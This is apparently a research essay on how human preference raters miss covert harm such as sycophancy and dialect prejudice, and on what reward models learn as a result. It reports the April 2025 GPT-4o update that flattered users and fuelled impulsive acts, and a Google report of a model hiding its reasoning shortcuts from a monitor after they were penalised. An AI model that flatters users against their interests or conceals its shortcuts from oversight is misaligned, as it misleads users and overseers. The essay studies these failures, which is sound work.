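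We would expect roughly this result if people judge flattery less well when it is aimed at them. But the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions, so the contrast may have other causes. Some Arena voters were surely testing the models with opinions they didn't hold. We also can't tell from a vote whether the voter missed the flattery or noticed it and liked it.

### How people rate flattering advice

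Experiments on personal advice come closer to answering this question. The best known are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 2,405 participants were Americans taking a paid survey, not preference raters or ordinary chatbot users, but the experiments put them in the position of someone asking for advice. One experiment paid $2.50 for 12 minutes and another paid $4 for 20, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

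In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten to agree with the forum users. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model instructed to either approve or disapprove of what they had done.

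| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Chat about a real dispute | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

On seven-point scales, participants rated the flattering replies an estimated 9 to 15% better, and said they would be more likely to return to the same adviser. Flattery also left them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or change. Of the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the flattering condition.

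Many participants seem not to have noticed that the replies were one-sided. They often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the earlier version of the paper, they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the flattering model as after the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues did not ask directly whether the model was flattering them, so this evidence comes from what participants chose to write about their impressions. Someone who thinks they behaved well may also sincerely regard a reply that says so as fair. Still, if most participants had noticed the slant, we would expect fewer of them to praise the model's neutrality.

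People who were told that an AI wrote the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than people who were told a person wrote it, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. A warm, friendly style made no difference to how people judged the dispute. Raters who looked out for gushing language would therefore miss the harm in a coolly worded reply that told users they had done nothing wrong.

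Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral condition, which weakens the study as evidence about raters. In the live chat, the alternative to flattery was a model instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have rated flattery higher partly because they disliked being told off. A tactful reply that took both people's feelings seriously might have scored as well as the flattering one, and a preference rater could hope to see such a reply as the alternative.

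Each participant also read or talked to only one version. A rater who sees both replies side by side may notice that one never mentions the other person in the dispute, a common difference between the two versions. But the effect on perceived quality was no smaller when participants only imagined the dispute than when it was their own. Although the experiments aren't directly comparable, this suggests that a hired rater who has to imagine being the user could also be swayed by the flattery.

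### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Although nobody had designed it to, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's two published accounts of what happened contain no figures, but they describe what several groups noticed before the release.

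The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, so this feedback came from users rather than paid raters. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

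The company ran its usual checks before the launch. The new model generally did well on the offline tests, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The company then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by how their ratings and behaviour compared with those of other users.

OpenAI also had experienced model designers try the model by hand. They knew the company's written principles, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, and the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Even so, the testers did not explicitly flag it. Some worried about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They noticed something without identifying it, much like the crowdworkers who placed microaggressions near the middle of a scale of offensiveness.

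Despite a few people's unease, OpenAI released an update that its tests and users favoured, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see the problem from early usage and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The accounts don't fully explain why a problem that was obvious by Sunday did not show up in the user test. One plausible reason is that people enjoy a compliment and become suspicious only when they learn that the model gives everyone the same one. They can learn this by comparing answers after a public release, but not while trying out a model alone. Another plausible reason is that some test users did notice and gave a thumbs-up anyway. In either case, the buttons recorded whether people liked an answer, not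 whether it was good for them.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as a reason to block a launch even when user comparisons looked good. It planned to add an optional early testing phase for some releases and to use feedback in ways that favour users' long-term satisfaction. The company made these promises within days of the rollback, so they are evidence of what it thought had gone wrong but don't show whether the changes work.

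### Bad answers that nobody complains about

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied how often users point out problems, which matters to developers who rely on users to report them. The study covered 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The users had received free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. They were asking for help with their own tasks and were not paid to look for faults.

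An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those failures the user gave no open sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. The failures ranged from false information to answers that missed what the user wanted, and many were disappointing rather than harmful. One common type, which the researchers call "the confidence trap", is closer to covert harm. The model in the conversation gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, often with realistic-looking sources, and the user accepts it.

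The 79% may include failures that users noticed but didn't mention. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so they never complained in a later one. Someone who sees that an answer is useless may simply close the window. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures with no sign of a problem fell to 50%. That is the fairer figure, but a developer who counts complaints would still miss a large share of failures.

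Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, and many of them know enough to object when it doesn't. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend can't test the answer this way. Preference raters usually have to judge an answer without acting on it, so they often can't test it either.

To test whether newer models have the same problem, the researchers had four of them answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% with the original models to under 10% with the newest ones, and the AI labeller classed most of the remaining failures as invisible. The drop is encouraging, but the classification is weaker evidence here because the users who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers and so could not react to them.

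## How does the design of the rating task affect what raters notice?

Preference raters are usually asked only which answer is better, so a rater can notice a problem and answer honestly without the developer learning about it. The design of the form, the mix of items and the working conditions may also affect whether the rater notices the problem at all, though most of the evidence comes from people doing other tasks.

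### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Suppose both answers about the blood pressure tablets had suggested skipping them on good days. The rater must still pick one, and that choice counts in favour of an answer with the bad advice. An "about the same" button doesn't help much, because it covers two good answers as well as two bad ones.

If only the warmer answer advises skipping the tablets, the rater may vaguely remember that people shouldn't skip them. But that doubt counts for little against several paragraphs of sympathy and clear explanation, so the rater chooses the warmer answer. The form has no space to ask someone to check the advice.

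One remedy is to ask raters about harm separately. In Google and Jigsaw's study of covert toxicity, adding two such questions sharply reduced errors on one test item, but that item was an open insult, so the result mainly shows that specific questions help people apply a category. The harm ratings also have to be used to train the reward model, and those collected on OpenAI's InstructGPT form never were.

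The wording of a harm scale may also affect how raters score harm. *PluriHarms* asked people to score prompts from 0 to 100, using a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and a request for help trafficking children for 100. An insulting interview question looks trivial next to child trafficking. Prompts linked to psychological or social harm tended to get lower scores than those linked to crime, self-harm or harm to children. But raters may simply have thought them less serious, and the study did not test a milder example at the top of the scale.

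An "unsure" button would let raters record a suspicion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend one, along with a separate rating for each quality, but they did not test either. They point to opinion surveys, where adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the spread of answers. The DICES raters had an "unsure" option and rarely used it, so it may not collect many doubts unless the form prompts raters to report them.

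Asking raters to highlight text and write reasons would record more of what they notice than a preference alone. If a likeable answer includes a sentence about skipping tablets, a rater who highlights that sentence shows the developer which part was bad. A rater who writes "very kind, but is this safe?" at least raises the question of safety. But these additions may not make raters notice more, since a tired rater could easily write "clear and friendly" and move on.

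### One rater, two scores

All these formats assume that the rater has a judgement to record. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always do, and tested this by looking for people who had scored two nearly identical items.

The two existing datasets used here had raters score different things. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 crowdworkers from many countries scored language models' answers, with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. This task is close to preference rating. In *PluriHarms*, 100 crowdworkers scored users' prompts for harm, without seeing any answers.

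The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In *PluriHarms*, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in the main analysis, but the rate was about 55% in a robustness check with a far larger pool of pairs, so the PRISM rate is uncertain.

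In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt from the same model. The researchers sorted these cases into four kinds of response.

| Kind of response | What it means | One rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but must enter a number | "Hello", answered with an ordinary greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
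| Constructed preference | The rater makes up a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view that hasn't settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

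Constructed preferences, which raters form as they grade, matter most for covert harm. A rater who happens to be thinking about tone when the tablet answer appears will score the tone, but might have caught the bad advice on another day.

The researchers acknowledge that the labels are their own interpretations, and they could not observe what raters were thinking. They also judged whether a preference was plausible partly from the type of content, so it is unsurprising that they labeled every inconsistent score for a greeting a non-attitude. Because they classified only inconsistent cases, the table doesn't show how many of all the ratings reflect no real preference.

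### Does wording change how harmful a request looks?

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of wording using three pairs of prompts in *PluriHarms* that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. Between the two wordings, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most striking pair, both prompts sought instructions for pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one rater gave the first 100 and the second 0.

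In that pair, the prompt that averaged 80 mentioned overriding controls and "ignoring alarms", while the one that averaged 65 requested a plan to maximise power output and suppress automatic shutdowns. The danger was the same, but the second prompt sounded like an engineering goal and seemed milder to raters who probably knew little about reactors. This is one of the more direct signs that bland phrasing can hide harm from crowdworkers.

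A second pair of prompts, about finding weaknesses in software, is weaker evidence that wording affects ratings. Between the two prompts, 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49 because increases and decreases cancelled out. This looks more like ordinary noise than a shared reaction to wording. Nobody in *PluriHarms* rated an identical prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much scores would have changed with the same wording.

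The researchers also ran their own small survey of 15 people, using two pairs of reworded prompts. Wording made a statistically significant difference for one pair. They concede that seven pairs of prompts in total, four of which differed in substance, is a small sample, and that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed?

Both numbers in the paper's best-known result need correcting. The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100.

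The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points, half the gap.

To label the prompts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, removing the inconsistent raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Using only inconsistent raters changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two.

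Even 11% is probably high for ordinary data, because *PluriHarms* was designed to have 64% of its prompts at the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where small shifts easily change a majority. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would flip if a random half of the raters were removed, but some surely would on such borderline prompts.

A more serious doubt concerns how they decided who was inconsistent. For this analysis they did not use the pairs of similar prompts. They grouped prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

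inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

A low value means that the rater scores everything in a theme alike. But *PluriHarms* deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, so a careful rater should often give different scores within a theme. One rater might give 90 to every prompt that mentions self-injury, while another gives 20 to a question about avoiding the risks and 90 to a request for methods. The second rater is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones but is less consistent under the formula.

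This could explain part of the strong correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm ratings, because people who condemn whole topics give high scores. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the correlation as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive. If they are wrong, a developer who used the filter would discard some of the most sensitive raters.

One objection to their wider argument is that better statistical models could account for the noise. They reply that the errors lean in one direction, and that a model with extra noise terms still can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. To the objection that raters were careless, they reply that even raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent. They also found almost no link between inconsistency and demographic or psychological traits, so a developer can't screen out inconsistent raters in advance.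 To the objection that RLHF works well enough in practice, they concede that how these errors affect trained models is still an open question.

They suggest repeating 5% of items, which would add about 5% to a project's cost and reveal raters who answer at random. The repeats would not reveal ignorance, because a rater who has never heard the second meaning of "cosmopolitan" will approve it every time.

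### Harm that raters seldom meet

People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare, even if it is no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first visual search experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% of displays did.

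Experts are also subject to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Targets turn up in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

After a long run of harmless items, people seem to expect another one and need more evidence before they report harm (a stricter criterion). Their attention also seems to drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public on searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and concluded that drifting attention was the main cause of the misses.

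*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including obvious ones such as making people slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also produced more false alarms.

The closest test to data labelling is in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), where participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. In an experiment with students, when a tenth of the pictures showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven missed slightly more.

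Majority voting helps only when the typical rater is right more often than wrong. If each rater independently misses a harm 60% of the time, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%, so adding raters from the same pool would make the vote more likely to miss it.

Epping and colleagues next ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, who competed for small prizes. A fifth of the pictures awaiting labels showed cancerous cells. The app also showed users pictures with known answers and gave them feedback on those. When half of the feedback pictures showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled pictures but raised more false alarms. This suggests that users became readier to label cells as cancerous, with little sign that they got better at telling cancerous cells from others.

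The researchers also varied the response format, asking some users for a yes or no and others for a probability. With either format, individuals missed 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells when feedback matched the real mix. Combining nine yes-or-no answers reduced the miss rate to 28%, and averaging nine probabilities reduced it much further, because probabilities record partial suspicion that yes-or-no answers lose. Suppose five people think a cell is 40% likely to be cancerous and four think it is 90% likely. A majority would vote that the cell is not cancerous, but the average probability that it is cancerous would be 62%.

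The team then tried to correct people's estimates with

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the original estimate and f the corrected one. They chose α and β to fit the pictures with known answers. When feedback matched the real mix, correcting only each user's own estimates made matters worse than leaving them alone. Where the average of those corrected estimates put the chance of cancer at roughly a third, about three quarters of the cells were in fact cancerous. Correcting the crowd's average as well cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. To copy the method for covert harm, a developer would need a stock of answers whose harmfulness was already settled.

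There appears to be no published test of the low-prevalence effect in preference rating or text moderation. I expect some of it to carry over, because raters' minds wander too. But the parallel is loose, because a preference rater chooses between two answers and never reports "no harm here", so can't form a habit of answering "no". The rater also hasn't been told what to look for. The parallel is much closer when raters are asked a separate question about harm and most of the answers they grade are harmless.

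The proportion of harmful items should also affect how we read earlier results. Half of the sentences that Kruk and colleagues showed crowdworkers contained a dog whistle, and the DICES researchers aimed for about half of their conversations to be unsafe. If people miss rare harms in text more often, as they do rare targets in pictures, the same raters would miss a larger share in ordinary work, where harm is rarer. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) notes that moderation queues can consist mostly of harmless material, and proposes using a language model to remove much of it first. Harm would then be less rare in what the human reader sees, but the reader would never see harmful items that the model removed by mistake.

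### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents, gives the best recent description of the job. It reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques several answers. According to the instructions, answers should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and contractors should escalate potential safety concerns. Contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

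These raters can therefore record a suspicion in two ways that simply choosing a preferred output doesn't allow. They also sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which should help when harm depends on who is asking. There is no public figure for how often they escalate something subtle, as opposed to an open threat.

Pay for AI training work varies widely. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes offers to attorneys at that higher rate. Advertised rates don't show what workers actually earn. An AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), gives a harsher picture. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on American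 data workers, lists complaints including low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, introduces a book about Venezuelans on platforms that pay by the task, and notes that similar terms are spreading to doctors and lawyers.

Badly paid raters may plausibly miss more harm, since someone paid per task loses money by stopping to look up a phrase, but none of the evidence above shows that they do. The nearest experimental evidence is again from visual search, where *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when every target earned the same. This suggests that what raters are paid for may matter as much as how much they are paid.

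Reliable figures for how long preference raters get per comparison are hard to find. One worker's account in a Chinese news feature (凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026)) gives an idea of the pace. The data company Mercor offered her work assessing chatbot conversations at half past six on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted because an earlier project had disappeared within days, and she worked until she had to sleep. Such fatigue probably harms accuracy, but one anonymous account can't show by how much. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved many wrong answers under a tight time limit, but the study did not compare different limits.

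The evidence on instructions is stronger because of the Google and Jigsaw result. However, clearer guidelines are also a form of training, and they can make raters more likely to flag any output, whether or not it is harmful.

Some raters use AI to do their grading. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors have dismissed people for this. One contractor said it happened "all the time". The rules ban AI tools, and for contractors who review others' work, the ban also covers Grammarly and translation software. Nobody has shown how raters' use of AI affects the detection of covert harm, and the effect could go either way. The language models that Kruk and colleagues tested recognised dog whistles better than crowdworkers did, so a rater who breaks the rules might catch one that an honest rater would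 miss, though the developer would then be getting a model's opinion when it had paid for a human's.

Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices dilute other raters' judgements, while deliberately bad ones push the data towards harm. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

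## What does a reward model learn when raters miss covert harm?

Most raters often miss the same dog whistle, so a majority vote can't correct the mistake as it can correct one rater's random clicks. The effect of these shared mistakes on a reward model can partly be calculated. But models also pick up prejudices before any rater sees their answers, which makes it hard to tell how much harm the raters let through.

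### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer should win half the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Turned round, the formula gives the difference in reward from how often A wins:

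rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters compare a warm answer, A, that advises skipping blood pressure tablets on good days with a plainer answer, B, that omits this advice. Raters who notice the bad advice always choose B. The rest find A slightly more engaging and choose it 60% of the time. If 10% of raters notice, A wins 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to them gives A a reward 0.16 higher than B's.

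| Raters who notice the harm | Comparisons that A wins | A's reward minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +0.41 |
| 10% | 54% | +0.16 |
| One in six | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 95% | 3% | −3.48 |

The harmful answer, A, gets the lower reward only when more than one rater in six notices the harm. The last row, where A's reward is lower by about 3.5, is closer to what happens with open harm, such as a slur.

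The 10% who noticed narrowed the gap, which would have been 0.41 without them. If the two answers had been equally engaging, those raters would have been enough to put A behind, with A winning only 45% of comparisons and getting a reward 0.20 below B's. So a few alert raters can protect a reward model from covert harm when nothing else makes the harmful answer more appealing, but not when the harm comes with something people like, as flattery does.

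Further training can magnify even a reward difference as small as 0.16. In the standard mathematics of RLHF, a fully trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are its starting odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB) / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a model that used to give both answers equally often would give A about five times as often as B. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the actual shift would probably be smaller.

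Majority voting makes the error worse. If five raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins about 57% of the pairs, and the difference in reward rises from 0.16 to about 0.30. A three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, so the outvoted raters' judgments are lost. Other ways of combining votes keep more of that information.

Random errors are much less damaging. Suppose 95% of raters notice the harm, but a fifth of all choices are coin tosses because people are tired. A now wins about 12% of comparisons instead of 3%, and its reward is 1.96 below B's instead of 3.48. B still has the higher reward, and no amount of random choice would change that on average.

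Collecting more ratings helps with random errors, which average out, but it can make the effect of missed harm worse. If raters prefer the harmful output in 54 of 100 comparisons, the result could easily be chance. The same split in 10,000 comparisons is very unlikely to be chance, so a reward model with more data learns the wrong ranking more reliably.

The example assumes that everyone who notices the harm votes against it, which is optimistic given what Valentino and colleagues found. It also has many people judge a single pair, A and B, whereas a real reward model has to generalise from thousands of different pairs. A model that can't recognise coded language might treat objections to it as noise, while one trained on a lot of far-right text might learn the pattern from a few objections.

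### Stereotypes before and after human feedback

To test this directly, researchers would measure how many raters notice a covert harm and then train a reward model on the raters' choices. They have mostly looked instead for covert prejudice in models already trained with human feedback. The best-known attempt is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024).

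The researchers adapted a linguistics method in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speaker. They gave language models tweets in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version begins "I am so happy". A prompt then said that a person who says this "tends to be", and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" was more probable after the African American English version than after the standard one, the model associated laziness with the dialect.

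They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with matched meanings and another 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect. The adjectives came from studies that asked Americans about ethnic stereotypes in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012, so the researchers could compare the models with people from different periods.

The 12 model versions came from five families, and the newest was GPT-4. Their associations with the dialect were more negative than any the human studies had recorded about African Americans, and closest to those recorded in 1933. The models gave much more positive associations when asked openly about African Americans. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain it.

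Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical cases. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In trials where they saw only a text by the defendant, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

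Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, examines human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The preprint lists each model's strongest associations and their average favourability on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

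| Test | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given only the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

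The open stereotypes improved greatly, while the covert ones barely changed. The small change in the covert stereotypes' favourability was well within chance, and the rise in their strength from 0.153 to 0.187 was not statistically significant either. Hofmann and colleagues write in their discussion that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't establish that. The gap between open and covert prejudice did widen, because the open stereotypes improved.

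The comparison has only one model on each side and nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a modest improvement in the covert stereotypes. GPT-3.5 was also a later model, and OpenAI had probably made other changes besides adding human feedback.

### Were the raters to blame?

Raters may have punished the open racism and missed the covert kind. That would fit the arithmetic above, which predicts a strong penalty for harm that nearly everyone sees and a weak one, or none, for harm that few people see. But Hofmann and colleagues did not test any raters, and other causes would produce the same pattern.

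Raters did not create the prejudice, though they may have failed to remove it. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, older models trained without human feedback, associated the dialect most strongly with the adjectives "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Hofmann and colleagues trace such associations to the web text from which models first learn language, which includes parodies of Black speech.

Raters may never have had the chance to notice this prejudice. A rater sees a finished answer, while the prejudice showed up as small differences in probability between two versions of a tweet. A rater would have to see both versions to notice it, as with Jamal's and Connor's interview questions. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that common datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If so, even perfectly sensitive raters would have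 left the prejudice unchanged. This seems a better explanation than inattentive raters, though both could be true.

Another possibility is that training teaches models to be careful only when race is obvious. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the original version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the version that had alignment training. Some of their 9,232 prompts asked directly how far the model agreed that "black" goes with words such as "revolver". Others asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised it on the pairing tasks from 64.1% to 91.4%.

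Sun and colleagues then examined the internal representations of a smaller Llama 3 model. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned version mostly represented "black" and "white" as colours, while the original version represented both meanings. When the researchers took the aligned model's representation of these words from a prompt that was clearly about race and inserted it into the pairing tasks, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They conclude that a model that doesn't represent race doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism.

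That account doesn't depend on raters being inattentive, but the measure behind it is open to doubt. The model may pair "black" with "revolver" because it treats "black" as the colour of the gun rather than as a race. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model gave the biased answer 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from random pairing. The rise to 91.4% is therefore weak evidence that alignment made the model more prejudiced against Black people.

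Still, training against visible faults could plausibly leave hidden ones in place or even encourage them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reports that it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty cut openly discussed shortcuts by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

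A fairer test of the raters would give the same pairs of answers to two groups, only one of which knows the codes and stereotypes involved. Researchers would train a reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same language model, and compare how the two models score covertly harmful answers. Because the answers and the starting model would be the same, any difference would have to come from the raters.

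### Dialect against stated identity in newer models

GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 that Hofmann and colleagues tested are now several generations old. More recently, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether models respond differently to users who state their identity and users whose dialect suggests it. The study gave two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. The models had to reply with one sentence.

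Three versions of the instruction began by describing the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Three others did not describe the user and were written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The sentence opening stayed the same.

Haq and Saldías report that Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when users claimed to be Black than when they claimed to be White. With the dialect instructions, Gemma almost never refused, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". Qwen never refused.

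The detailed counts support a less dramatic reading, in which most of the difference came from whether the instruction mentioned the user's identity. Of 1,743 replies that counted as refusals, only 38 were explicit refusals on policy grounds, and the user who claimed to be White received the most (15). The rest were mostly evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The user who claimed to be Black received 630 of these evasions. The instruction in African American English drew 116, the one in standard English with no stated identity drew 95, and the one in Singaporean English drew 16. So African American English did not make the model less likely to refuse than standard English with no stated identity.

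The study also used an automatic classifier to measure how negatively each reply portrayed people, compared with the Wikipedia original. Stating a Black or Singaporean identity made replies slightly less negative than stating a White one. Writing the instructions in dialect made replies more negative than writing them in standard English, but only by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singaporean English on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with an AI model's help rather than collecting them from native speakers, so real users' messages might have a different effect.

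These results fit the idea that models handle a named identity more cautiously than an implied one. They don't update the finding about stereotypes, because Haq and Saldías measured how models wrote about Wikipedia topics, while Hofmann and colleagues measured what models assumed about the speaker. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) comes closer to doing so, since it tests for stereotypes about groups that the text suggests through typical characteristics instead of naming them. Bigger models were not reliably less biased. Llama 3.3 70B had an implicit bias score of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. The closed commercial models showed less stereotyping than the open ones.

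### Dialect and stereotypes in reward models

Reward models are a better place to look for the effect of raters, because developers train them directly on raters' choices. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, the paper's term for African American English. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into the dialect. A reward model is accurate on this benchmark if it scores the preferred answer higher than the rejected one.

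Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly favoured a refusal. When the researchers translated the question and answers into the dialect, the same model favoured the reply that gave out a PIN. Another model judged replies to a request for help with blood test results. It favoured a cautious reply that recommended a health professional when the answers were in standard English, but an eager offer to interpret the results when the answers were in the dialect.

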